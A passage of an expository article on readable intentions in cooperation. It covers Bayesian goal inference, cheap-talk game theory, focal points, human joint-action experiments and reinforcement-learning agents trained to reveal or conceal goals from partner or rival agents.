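# Why cooperation rewards readable intentions: teammates, teachers and robots working beside people

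## What a readable intention is, and when showing it pays

When two people carry a table and only one of them knows where it goes, the other has to work out the destination from how the first one moves. Psychologists study this kind of problem as joint action, economists study it as strategic communication, and roboticists meet it whenever a machine and a person work within reach of each other. One party has a plan, the other has to act on a guess about it, and the first can make guessing easier or harder. Partners usually gain when the plan is easy to read, even if making it so takes extra effort, whereas rivals usually gain by hiding it.

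In *Joint Action*, Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) describe how much information two people carrying a sofa exchange without speaking. Each can watch the other's eyes to check that both have noticed the dog in the way, and each can feel through the sofa which way the other is pushing and how fast. Much of this information is available whether or not either person means to give it. Some of it is deliberate, as when a carrier leans early into a turn, both to move the sofa and to show the partner where it is going. Vesper and colleagues call this sensorimotor communication, though signalling movement is a plainer name.

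### Intentions, and two ways of being easy to follow

An intention is a goal together with the steps an agent means to take towards it. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) distinguish the goal, which is the state of affairs a person wants, such as an open box, from the intention, which also includes the chosen means, such as fetching the key from the drawer. The distinction explains why it is hard to tell what someone intends from a movement alone. Someone who cuts up a box may be opening it or making kindling, and someone who hands over an object may be lending it, selling it or getting rid of it.

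Goals also nest inside one another. The carrier wants to take the table through the left-hand door because the study is behind it, and she wants it in the study because she plans to work there. Her partner needs to know which door she wants to use, but he can do his half of the job without knowing about her plan to work. So an agent can usually make itself readable by showing only the level of its plan at which its partner has to act.

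Behaviour is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly from what the agent does. It is predictable when an observer who knows the goal could have foreseen the behaviour. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argue that the two often conflict because they depend on inferences in opposite directions, from movement to goal for legibility and from goal to movement for predictability. Many roboticists had assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

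Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, take an example from handwriting. People write their diaries in a habitual hand, with as little effort as possible, and a friend who opened one would expect just that hand, however hard it was to read. A note meant for someone else gets clearer letters and takes more trouble. Movement shows the same split when two possible targets stand side by side. A hand that reaches straight for the right-hand object takes the path that anyone would expect, yet for much of the way the path fits the left-hand object nearly as well. If the hand swings out to the right first, the onlooker knows sooner which object it is going for, at the price of a longer and odder path. (Where only one goal could explain the movement, the conflict disappears, and the expected path is also the readable one.)

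Researchers who study repeated choices use "predictable" slightly differently, to mean regular. In *Communication and action predictability*, for example, Woźniak and Knoblich (2022) treat players as more predictable the more they favour some options over others across a series of trials.

### How a watcher infers a goal

The usual account of how an observer gets from an action to a goal rests on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

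P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given what the agent has just done. On the right, P(goal) is how likely that goal seemed before the action, and P(action | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the watcher calculates the right side for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

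Suppose the table is equally likely to be going to the dining room on the left or the study on the right. Suppose also that six in ten people heading for the dining room would drift left within the first few steps, but only one in ten of those heading for the study would. If the carrier drifts left, her partner can compare 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the dining room with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the study, which makes the dining room about 86% likely. If both groups drifted left equally often, he would learn nothing from the drift. His prior expectations also matter. If nine in ten tables in this house go to the study, the same drift makes the dining room only 40% likely, and he will still expect the study. An agent with an unusual goal therefore has to give a stronger signal than one with an ordinary goal.

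To use the formula, an observer needs a value for P(action | goal). Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers get it by expecting others to take a roughly efficient route to what they want. Observers then ask which goal would make the route they saw a sensible one. In the model, each step carries a small penalty until the agent arrives, and the agent usually takes the best available step, with a single parameter setting how reliably it does so. A small detour is strong evidence if the watcher expects near-perfect efficiency, because an agent with the other goal would hardly have made it, but it may be noise if the watcher expects sloppiness. Baker and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements of animated figures moving through simple mazes and found that it predicted them well. They limit the claim to such displays,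 and the model assumes that the figure knows the whole maze. If a person carrying a table is wrong about which room is free, their efficient route to the wrong room will mislead anyone who reasons in this way.

Dragan and Srinivasa apply the same idea to robot arms, treating less efficient paths as less probable. An agent who wants to be readable needs an observer model, a working assumption about how the watcher infers goals from her actions. She then picks an action from which that watcher will infer her actual goal.

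### When clarity pays

The argument for taking that trouble has four premises:

1. The partner's best action depends on the actor's goal.
2. The partner does not know the goal.
3. The actor shares in the partner's success.
4. Making the goal readable costs the actor less than the actor's share of the gain.

If all four conditions hold, the actor does better to make the goal readable. The fourth depends on how several quantities combine, as in this invented example. The goal is A or B, with equal odds. If the actor takes an ambiguous path, he loses no points, but his partner has to guess the goal and is right half the time. A clear path loses the actor 1 point and removes the doubt. A correct match gives the partner 10 points, and the actor receives a share k of that. The actor can then expect 5k points from the ambiguous path and 10k − 1 from the clear one, so the clear path is better for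 him when k × 10 × 0.5 > 1, that is, when k > 0.2.

| Actor's share k | Ambiguous path | Clear path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −5 | −11 |

With k = 1 the two are in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward, so helping a partner also helps oneself. With k = −1 they are rivals, and the clear path hurts the actor because it takes effort and reveals her intention. Values in between describe mixed-motive situations, where interests overlap only in part. At k = 0.1, the clear path would bring the partner an extra 5 and take effort worth 1 from the actor, but she still will not choose it, because the partner's gain is worth only 0.5 to her. The partner would gladly compensate her for the effort if he had a way to do so.

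Close partners can also do better than the 9 in the table. If both know that an ambiguous path means A, the actor needs to take a clear one only when the goal is B, and with k = 1 her average rises to 9.5. This is a convention, a shared rule for reading signals that works because both sides follow it, not because the signal resembles its meaning. It saves effort, but a partner who doesn't know the rule has to guess whenever the goal is A.

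### Why a watcher may doubt the signal

The example assumes that the watcher believes what the path seems to show, which is reasonable between partners. A rival, though, can give up 1 to take a path that points to A when the goal is B. If the watcher is fooled, he gets nothing and the rival ends up with −1, much better than the −5 of the ambiguous path. A watcher who knows that he faces a rival will ignore the path and guess. The feint then brings the rival −6, so the ambiguous path is again the best choice. How much a watcher can learn from a movement therefore depends on what he believes about k. Observers can judge k from behaviour too, at least roughly. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended inverse planning to several agents to model how people decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

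In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a sender conveys to a less-informed receiver when their interests only partly overlap. The receiver reads the sender's message and chooses an action that determines how well both of them do. Economists call this cheap talk because the message has no direct effect on how well either side does. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the fact lies in.

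The table can illustrate why. Suppose it belongs somewhere along a ten-metre wall, with every spot equally likely, and the carrier who knows the right spot wants the table one metre further along than her partner does. If he trusted her to name the exact spot, she would add a metre. He would learn to subtract it, she would add more, and her figures would soon be useless to him. A less precise message can be reliable. Suppose she reports only whether the right spot is in the first three metres or the remaining seven, and he puts the table in the middle of the stretch she names, at 1.5 or 6.5 metres. When the right spot is exactly 3 metres along, she wants the table at 4, which is 2.5 metres from either position, so she gains nothing by lying. When the right spot is anywhere else, the true report puts the table closer to where she wants it. She could reliably report which of three stretches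 contains the right spot if they disagreed by only half a metre, but if they disagreed by two and a half metres, he could learn nothing useful from her report.

Costless messages carry less information as interests diverge. Sobel and Crawford prove this by assuming that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium available. This is a significant assumption because there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on cheap talk, when interests are identical, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, talking gains the two sides no more than babbling would. When interests partly align, more talk may help. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single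 message, even when only one side has anything to reveal.

Movements usually take some effort. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which an agent may withhold information but cannot lie. A person carrying a table is somewhere in the middle, because she can feint towards the dining room but then has to walk back. In the invented example, a feint is no longer worthwhile once the effort it takes exceeds 5. Above that level, the watcher could safely believe a clear path even from a rival, though a rival would have no reason to offer him one.

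### Coordinating without a signal

Sometimes nobody can send a signal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) considers a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed on a place to meet. Asking himself where she would go does not help, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. He needs a place that each of them can expect the other to find obvious, which Schelling called a focal point.

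Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample, and people did far better than chance. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner's choice, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked to meet someone in New York with no agreed place or hour, a majority picked Grand Central Station and nearly all picked noon. (Schelling thought the station might have been popular partly because the sample came from New Haven, Connecticut.) A place needs to be more than conspicuous to become focal, and it helps if it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one.

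The spouses cooperate by being predictable rather than legible. Each succeeds by doing what the other expects, and neither has a plan that the other must discover.

Schelling then gave the players different preferences. In one version of the coin puzzle, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails reversed the prizes. Most players still chose heads (16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's), and Schelling concluded that together they did substantially better than at random. If every A is paired with every B, they match 58% of the time, which raises A's average winnings from the $1.25 of random choice to about $1.66 but leaves B's at $1.25. Heads was still a B's best reply to the A's choices. The expected choice can therefore be right for each player even when only one of them gains from the coordination.

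Another of his variants put two parachutists on a map. Player A could see where B had landed, but B could not see where A had, and both knew this. Most people in B's position stayed put, and almost everyone in A's position walked the whole way to B. B, whose position was visible, did better than A, so being readable can even help shift the work onto the other party when the two sides' interests only partly align.

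### Five conditions

Whether being readable is worthwhile depends on five conditions. First, the parties need a shared interest large enough to put k above the threshold. If shared interest is what drives people to make themselves clear, the same people should become harder to read when they compete. Second, the actor must know something the partner doesn't. Signaling what the partner already knows wastes effort, so a sensible actor should stop doing it. Third, the actor's share of the gain must outweigh the extra effort, the lost time or the worse path to the goal.

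The watcher also has to read the behaviour correctly, so the actor's model of the observer must roughly fit the person watching. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove that when a teacher and a learner each reason about the other by Bayes' rule, slight differences between their assumptions change the best way of communicating only slightly. The proof does not cover large differences. They add that the many models which stop after one or two rounds of such reasoning are much more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the other side, and a robot or a hurried person may well stop there.

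Finally, there must be no third party who exploits what the actor shows. A footballer who shows a team-mate where the pass is going also shows the defender. In the invented example with k = 1, the clear path is worth 4 more than the ambiguous one. If an onlooker can use the clear path to inflict a loss greater than 4, the ambiguous path is the better choice, even between perfect partners.

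## One task played as partners and as rivals

People rarely do exactly the same thing with a partner as against a rival, so it is hard to test whether partners become harder to read when they turn into rivals. For *Different action patterns for cooperative and competitive behaviour*, Georgiou, Becchio and colleagues (2007) recorded the hand movements of two people reaching for wooden blocks, who either joined their blocks in the middle of the table as partners or competed to put a block there first. The partners' movements were closely correlated, and people moved differently in both conditions than when they acted alone. In a follow-up, Becchio, Sartori and colleagues (2008) paired participants with an actor whose attitude sometimes clashed with the task, and the participants' movements shifted to match the actor's attitude.

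The follow-up suggests that the relationship has some effect of its own, but the original comparison is flawed because joining two blocks requires two people to match their timing and winning a race does not. Glover and Dixon (2017), in *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action*, point out that this difference may have contributed to the result, so they built a game in which only the players' aims changed.

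### Waiting for a key press

Glover and Dixon sat pairs of people facing each other with a keyboard between them, each resting a finger on one key. After a tone, one player (the leader) pressed a key, and the other (the follower) then pressed the second key as quickly as possible. The leader could wait as long as he liked before pressing. In the cooperative version, both players wanted the follower to react quickly. In the competitive version, the leader tried to slow the follower down. Neither could speak or move anything but the one finger, and the researchers gave no hint about how to help or hinder. Everyone played both roles in both versions, 15 rounds at a time. The researchers recruited 34 pairs and analysed 32, dropping two that did not follow the instructions.

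| | Partners | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's mean time from tone to press | 1,134 ms | 2,968 ms |
| Standard deviation of that time | 312 ms | 2,575 ms |
| Mean information in each press | 7.92 bits | 10.72 bits |
| Follower's mean reaction time | 199 ms | 232 ms |

Leaders who were helping settled into a fairly steady delay of about a second. Leaders who were hindering sometimes pressed early and sometimes kept the follower waiting for many seconds. The follower already knew what the leader would do and needed to know only when, so the game tests whether people make themselves predictable, not whether they make their intentions legible.

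The third row of the table is based on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the leader will press in the next millisecond, given that they haven't pressed yet. The follower needs to know this chance to be ready. Glover and Dixon estimated it by dividing each leader's press times into four equal groups, from fastest to slowest. Suppose the second group falls within a stretch of 100 ms. The chance of a press in any one of those milliseconds is 0.25 ÷ 100, or 0.0025. A quarter of the presses come before this stretch, so the researchers divide by the remaining 0.75, which gives a chance of 1 in 300. They convert this to bits by taking the logarithm to base 2 and reversing the sign, which gives 8.2 bits. If the same quarter of the presses were spread over 1,000 ms, the chance would fall to 1 in 3,000 and each press would carry 11.6 bits.

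The follower learns more from a press he expected less, so a higher number means a less predictable press. The averages in the table correspond to chances of roughly 1 in 240 per millisecond for partners and 1 in 1,700 for rivals, so at the moment it came, a partner's press was about seven times as likely as a rival's.

Followers reacted 33 ms later to a rival than to a partner. The leader's timing might have caused this, but competing might also have made followers tense or distracted. To separate these explanations, Glover and Dixon compared statistical models of the followers' reaction times, calculating how many times more probable the data were under one model than under another, after a penalty for complexity. (A ratio of about 3 is roughly as strong as the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.) Adding the bits to a model that contained only the relationship between the players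 improved it by a factor of more than 1,000. Adding the relationship to a model that contained only the bits gave a ratio of 0.38, so whether the leader was a partner or a rival was not worth including once the model accounted for how predictable a press was.

The leader's average delay and its standard deviation didn't improve on the bits as a predictor of followers' reaction times either. Followers were slower to react to less predictable leaders, and also to a leader's less predictable presses. The bits explain why followers were slower against rivals, but they accounted for only about 7% of the variation in reaction times.

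The leaders might still have given followers clues through a twitch or a glance. In a second experiment, Glover and Dixon replaced the leader with a drawing of a finger that pressed a button on a screen, using timings copied from the original leaders' presses. Sixty-four students did the follower's job alone. They took 310 ms on average to react when the timings came from partners and 346 ms when they came from rivals. The gap was about the same as in the first experiment, although everyone was slower. Each extra bit also delayed people by about as much as before. The effect of timing therefore cannot depend on subtle body language or on having another person at the table.

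This time the bits did not account for the whole gap, since adding the condition to the model improved it by a factor of 6.8. Glover and Dixon suggest that these students had a poorer sense of when to expect a press because they had never played the leader and had only a few rounds to learn. A message before each block also told them that the computer would try to make it easy or hard to respond quickly, which may have changed how they prepared.

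Being helpful took the leaders very little effort. They did not have to hurry, and a partner's average delay of 1,134 ms is far longer than it takes to press a key after a tone. Glover and Dixon think the leaders may have been making sure that the follower was ready, or may have found that a steady rhythm took less concentration than a fast reaction. The experiment shows what people do when k, the actor's share of the partner's gain, changes from positive to negative, but not how much effort they will spend to be readable, because the game required hardly any.

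### Matching choices with and without words

In the cooperative version of Woźniak and Knoblich's rock-paper-scissors game, two players each scored 2 points when they chose the same object. They sat on opposite sides of a wooden barrier, and after each round they learned only whether they had succeeded.

In every round the computer blocked one object for each player, at random and independently, so that partners couldn't match every time by always choosing rock. Silent partners can do no better than to agree on a ranking, such as rock whenever possible and paper otherwise. On average, both players can choose rock in four rounds out of nine and both have to choose paper in one, so this strategy yields an average of 10 matches in a block of 18 rounds, compared with 6 by chance.

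In the competitive version of the first experiment, the first player still scored by matching the second player's choice, but the second player now scored by choosing the object that would beat the first player's choice. The first player therefore had the same immediate aim in both versions.

To measure how regular each player was, the researchers used choice entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of rounds in a block in which the player chose object i. A player who chooses all three objects equally often scores the maximum, 1.585 bits. The lowest possible score in this game is 0.918, because the computer blocks every player's favourite in a third of the rounds. Without this restriction, a player who always chose rock would score 0.

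The 20 pairs in the first experiment made more regular choices as partners than as rivals. This was true even of the players whose task was to match in both versions, so the relationship changed their behaviour. The regularity helped only a little. Pairs averaged about 7 matches per block, with a range of 5 to 9.5, which was one match more than luck would give, out of a possible gain of four. Thirty of the 40 players said that they had tried some version of the ranking strategy, but many were inconsistent about their second choice. In several pairs, one player stuck to a favourite object, which could help only if the other noticed and adapted, but the other did not follow. Some of these players kept going, while others became discouraged and went back to choosing at random.

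Among partners, more regular players won more often (the correlation between entropy and wins was −0.58). The correlation among rivals was weaker but in the same direction (−0.38), which is odd because being regular should hurt a rival. The correlation among rivals did not reappear in either of the later experiments.

In the second experiment, each player in 20 new pairs could press a button before choosing, which lit a green rectangle on both players' screens. The light had no agreed meaning, so the players had to invent one, and nine pairs did. In two pairs, both players chose paper by default. A player whose paper was blocked pressed the button, and both then switched to rock if they could. This convention succeeds in seven rounds out of nine, which raises the expected score from 10 matches per block to 14. The nine successful pairs averaged 10.3 matches, and the best of them averaged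 13.1. The other eleven averaged 5.9, no better than chance.

Even with a signal, these players made more regular choices as partners than as rivals, and those who sent the most informative signals also tended to make the most regular choices. One bit from each player was not enough to settle every round, so habit was still useful.

In the third experiment, another 20 pairs could talk while choosing. All but one pair came close to a perfect score, most within two or three blocks. Typically one player proposed an object and the other said yes or no. At first they spoke in full sentences, but soon they said only the names of the objects. From the seventh block onwards, the entropy of their words had fallen to about that of their choices, so they were saying little more than the task required. Meanwhile, their choices had become less predictable than those of rivals.

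Woźniak and Knoblich conclude that people stop trying to be predictable once talking makes it unnecessary, but the rules of the game may exaggerate this effect. In two rounds out of three, the computer blocks different objects for the two players, which leaves only one object that both can choose. A pair can therefore match every time only by spreading its choices almost evenly, which means an entropy of at least about 1.53 bits.

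Even so, the experiments show that readable behaviour and explicit messages can replace one another. A partner needs to know what the other person is about to do, and can learn it from that person's habits or by being told. The partners who talked knew what each other would choose, but an onlooker who saw only their choices would have found them harder to predict than rivals. The regularity of someone's actions is therefore a poor measure of how well a partner understands them, unless the researcher also knows what the two have said to each other.

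Woźniak and Knoblich never let rivals signal or talk, so they did not test how people use messages against each other. The second and third experiments are also less tightly controlled than the first, because the rivals played the ordinary game, in which both players try to choose the winning object. Competing may also have affected how pairs played later, since in the second experiment those who had played as rivals first did worse when they became partners.

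### Training an agent to reveal or hide its goal

When the players are software agents, a designer can decide how readable they should be. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice who knows the goal of a task. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. The researchers wanted to prepare Alice for a friend or an enemy without letting her practise with Bob or giving her an observer model. They did this by changing what her training rewards:

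training objective = expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The state is Alice's position, and I stands for mutual information, which here is the average amount by which seeing her action reduces uncertainty about her goal for a watcher who knows where she is. Alice gains by revealing her goal if β is positive and by hiding it if β is negative. The size of β determines how much ordinary reward she will give up to do either.

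Suppose that Alice is heading for a door on the left or a door on the right, with equal odds. A watcher starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount that a fair coin toss settles. If her first step is always towards the correct door, it removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. If she always begins by walking straight ahead, it is 0. If she steps towards the correct door 80% of the time and towards the other door 20% of the time, it is 0.28 bits. (In the key-pressing game, more bits meant a worse-informed follower, because they measured how much he still didn't know when the press came. Here more bits mean a better-informed watcher.)

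To calculate this during training, the program compares two sets of probabilities. One is Alice's policy for her current goal, π_g, which gives the probability of each action in each position. The other is her average policy, π₀, which is what someone would expect of her without knowing the goal. In each position, the program calculates

Σ π_g(action) × log₂ [π_g(action) ÷ π₀(action)]

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the 80% example, the average policy is to step left or right equally often, so the sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5), which gives the same 0.28 bits. Averaged over the positions that Alice visits and the goals she might have, the divergence equals the mutual information. Training then repeats the following steps:

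1. The program picks a goal at random and puts Alice in a starting position.
2. Alice acts according to her current policy until the episode ends.
3. For each move, the program calculates the divergence, multiplies it by β and adds the result to her reward.
4. It makes a move more likely if the total that followed was higher than expected from that position, and less likely if it was lower.
5. It also adjusts her probabilities directly in each position she visited, so that her policies for different goals move further apart if β is positive and closer together if β is negative.

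The fourth step teaches Alice to reach places where she can reveal or hide her goal later, and the fifth changes how much her actions reveal at her current position. Once Alice is trained, the researchers fix her policy and train Bob. He sees her position and action at each time step, and a small neural network with a memory uses these to update his belief about her goal.

The first test used a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. Alice gained 1 point for reaching the correct corner and lost 1 for reaching the wrong one. With β at 0.025, she generally turned left or right straight away, so her first move revealed the goal. With β at −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes took the same number of steps. With β at 0, her route was a random mixture of the two.

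Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to share it, and she reached it first correspondingly more often. An Alice trained with β at 0 fell in between, but closer to the one that shared. The researchers trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice. They reported only the best of each ten Bobs, which would have done better than an average Bob, because they wanted to estimate how well a capable friend or enemy could do.

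Alice could hide her goal in this game without giving anything up, but in a second game she had to travel farther to hide it. Alice and Bob each had to collect a key before going through one of two doors, and Bob's route was shorter, so he could win if he learned early which door was the right one. Alice could take the key for her particular door or make a longer trip for a master key that opened both. When β was −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key when starting from about half of her possible positions, so Bob could not tell until later where she was going. He reached the goal first or at the same time in far fewer than half of the episodes. When β was 0 or 0.25, Alice always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her almost every time.

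Alice could hide her goal from Bob without having met him. If the mutual information between her actions and her goal is zero, nobody can use her actions to guess the goal better than chance. Partners have no matching guarantee. High mutual information means that the goal can be worked out in principle, but Strouse and colleagues note that Bob may lack the computing power to do so. The measure also ignores what an action would naturally suggest. If Alice always stepped left when her goal was on the right, and right when it was on the left, her actions would carry a full bit of information about the goal, but a newcomer would go to the wrong corner. The ordinary reward discourages such detours. Bob would not have exposed the problem, though, because he had 200,000 training steps to learn her habits.

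The formula also only approximates what Alice's designers care about. If there are two possible goals and Bob only has to name the right one, giving him more information always improves his chances. With more goals, or with a deadline, the connection between information and success is less direct. Both games had only a handful of actions and positions, which the program could list in full. The designers also had to choose β before training because Alice could not work out whether Bob was a partner or a rival.

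### What clarity costs an artificial partner

In 2011, before Strouse and colleagues, van Dijk and Polani explored building information about a goal into an agent's training, according to *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020). The 2020 paper adapts the idea to privacy. Its agent conceals part of its situation, rather than its goal, from an adversary who cannot see the situation and tries to infer it from the agent's actions.

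Neither of Alice's games required her to give up reward to be clear, although this is the sacrifice that a cooperative partner may have to make. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, built a method in which the sacrifice is easier to see. Unlike Strouse and colleagues, they give the agent an explicit observer model. The agent has already learned a separate policy for each of several tasks, and it assumes that the watcher is trying to work out which policy it is following. It then adjusts the value of each action:

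adjusted value = expected future reward + α × log P(correct policy | action, state)

The logarithm is zero when the action makes the watcher certain of the correct policy, and it falls further below zero as the action makes the other policies seem more likely. A larger α therefore makes the agent avoid ambiguous actions more strongly. The designer can apply this adjustment to existing policies without retraining them.

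Their main test used a tunnel with obstacles and patches of different colours. Each policy earned points for walking on one colour and had no reason to avoid the rest. The adjusted agent began to steer around the other colours, since walking on them might suggest that it was collecting those instead. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, report what happened as α increased:

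| α | Legibility score | Reward from its own colour (ratio) | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

Raising α, the weight on clarity, from 0 to 1 increased legibility by 60% and lowered the share of tunnels completed by four percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered completion by another eight points and added very little legibility. These legibility scores assume a watcher who knows the agent's own policies. A person might need stronger hints or miss some of the hints that count toward the score.

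The same paper summarises a study with human participants in which a simulated robot described its plan one action at a time. When the robot used its observer model to choose which actions to mention first, people guessed its goal much sooner than when it listed the actions in forward or reverse order. The most informative actions to mention were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal. An agent can therefore use one model of its observer to decide both how to move and what to say, which is useful if movements and messages can substitute for each other.

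Alice's training with action information also assumes that Bob can see everything she does. Strouse and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring how much her positions reveal when Bob cannot see her actions, which worked about as well on the small grid. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) deals with watchers who see only some positions. In one example, an agent heading for the left-hand goal avoids going directly to a visible square because being seen there would make the middle goal seem slightly more likely.

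None of this shows that a clearer agent makes its team faster, since the time it spends signalling may cancel out the time its partner saves. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, measured both effects in teams of two agents. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six pieces of food, and a follower had to infer each target from the leader's movements. The team could pick up a piece only after both agents had reached it. The researchers compared leaders that moved efficiently with leaders trained to make their targets clear, in about 250 simulations for each of seven grid sizes.

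With the clear leader, the follower identified each target half a step to one step sooner on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids. The team also finished sooner on five of the seven grids and about equally fast on the other two. Bigger grids gave the leader more room to choose a distinctive route, and the follower wasted less time walking towards the wrong food.

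Faria and colleagues then added opponents. Two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order, while the prey kept as far from them as possible. On a 10-by-10 grid, the team with the clear leader needed about 90 steps and the team with the efficient leader about 113. On the two larger grids, the teams were equally fast, although the leader's clarity still helped the follower identify the next target on the middle-sized grid.

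Faria and colleagues warn that transparency may give opponents time to organise. The prey in this experiment, though, reacted only to the hunters' positions and did not try to work out which prey would be targeted next, so they could not have exploited the leader's intention. A more likely explanation, which the researchers also give, is that an efficient leader heads straight for its target, leaving the prey less time to cluster together than a leader that makes detours to signal to the follower. They suggest that a leader could signal while the prey are spread out and switch to the direct route when the prey begin to form groups.

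## Partners who move so that the other can tell the target

The software leaders were clear because a designer had rewarded them for it, but people who know something their partner needs often make their movements clearer without being asked. In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions* (2013), Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues had pairs grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, either at its narrow top or at its wide base. The leader heard where to grasp it, and the follower heard only whether to copy the leader or do the complementary action. Although nobody had told them to communicate, leaders heading for the top raised their hands higher than they otherwise would, and leaders heading for the base kept them lower. They also varied their movements less, much as the helpful leaders in the key-pressing game kept to a steady delay.

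### Higher taps for farther targets

Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, asked pairs to tap a series of targets in time with each other without speaking. Only the leader knew where the next target was. Leaders lifted their hands higher between taps, and the extra height grew with the distance to the target. A long reach tends to go higher than a short one anyway, so the leaders were exaggerating a difference that followers could already have used to judge the distance. The leaders stopped exaggerating when their partners could see only part of their movements.

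Pairs tapped together more closely and more steadily when they had a full view of each other. This doesn't prove that the exaggeration helped, because a full view also gives the follower more ordinary information about where a hand is going. Vesper and Richardson therefore ran a second experiment with observers who had not taken part in the tapping. These observers found it easier to predict the target when the leader had adjusted the height. According to Vesper and Sevdalis (2020), in *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, simple still images were enough for outsiders to do this. The followers very probably used the same information, though the evidence for this is less direct.

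Vesper and Sevdalis also describe an experiment in which partners tried to finish simple reaching movements at the same time. Those who could see each other exaggerated the height of their movements and were better synchronised than those who could not. Vesper and Sevdalis credit the exaggeration, but here too, seeing each other may itself have helped. Pianists playing duets signalled more when they had less information. When researchers restricted what the pianists could hear of each other, the pianists raised their fingers higher and used sight to stay together.

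### Signals for a partner who can only hear

If movements are out of sight, a leader can still vary how long they last, a possibility that Vesper (2016) raised in a workshop talk. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, tested 65 students who had to press a starting key and then one of four target keys. Each key sounded a tone for as long as the student held it down. In the cooperative version, students had to convey the target without words to a partner in the next room, who could hear the tones but see nothing. (There was no partner. The researchers invented one, and the experimenter left for a few minutes to "check" on the other room.)

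On one keyboard, the four targets lay 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm away in the same direction. On the other, all four were 20 cm away, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. The researchers made the more distant keys larger, from 1 cm wide at 10 cm to 4 cm wide at 40 cm, so that every target was equally hard to hit. Every key on both keyboards had a difficulty of 4.32 by the standard measure, log₂(2 × distance ÷ width).

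Students working alone held the farthest key for less time than the other three. When they had to inform a partner, they held each key longer the farther away it was, so the farthest key got the longest tone. They also took longer to move and longer overall to make themselves understood, but only the time on the target key formed a clear code for the target. Holding a key a little longer is a convenient signal because the sender has already reached the key and no longer risks missing it.

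Fifty of the 65 senders reported using longer presses for farther keys. On the second keyboard, no corner naturally matched a longer or shorter press, so the senders had to invent a convention. Thirty-one used reading order (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right), ten went clockwise, six went anticlockwise and others used their own rules.

Zhang and colleagues scored the clarity of each code by dividing the average increase in holding time from one key to the next by the average variation in holding time for a single key. Senders scored higher on the distance keyboard. On the corner keyboard, they fell into four groups with average scores of 5.48, 2.98, 0.06 and −3.40. The 11 senders in the last group held the bottom-right key for less time than the top-left one, so a partner who expected reading order would have gone to the wrong corner. Averaging the three increases leaves only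 the difference between the first and last keys, so a sender who mixed up the middle two would not score lower.

The experiment had no real listener, so it shows what senders tried to say but not whether anyone would have understood. Other people do read such cues, but they disagree more as the goal becomes more remote. Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions*, showed 50 people online a box sliding at various speeds towards a hidden area and asked whether its destination was near or far. For half of them, the box slid all the way to its destination. For the other half, it stopped midway and then jumped there. Speed guided people's answers in both groups, but people in the second group differed more in which speed they matched with which destination. Two further experiments indicated that people could see the differences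 in speed but disagreed about what those differences meant.

The senders in Tianjin signaled a farther target by making the movement last longer, which meant moving more slowly over the same stretch. The researchers had expected people to take fast movements as a sign of a far target, because hands reach higher speeds on long reaches. Long reaches also take more time, so both rules resemble natural movement in some way, and a watcher who picks the wrong one will misread the signal.

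### Why a mover departs from the cheapest path

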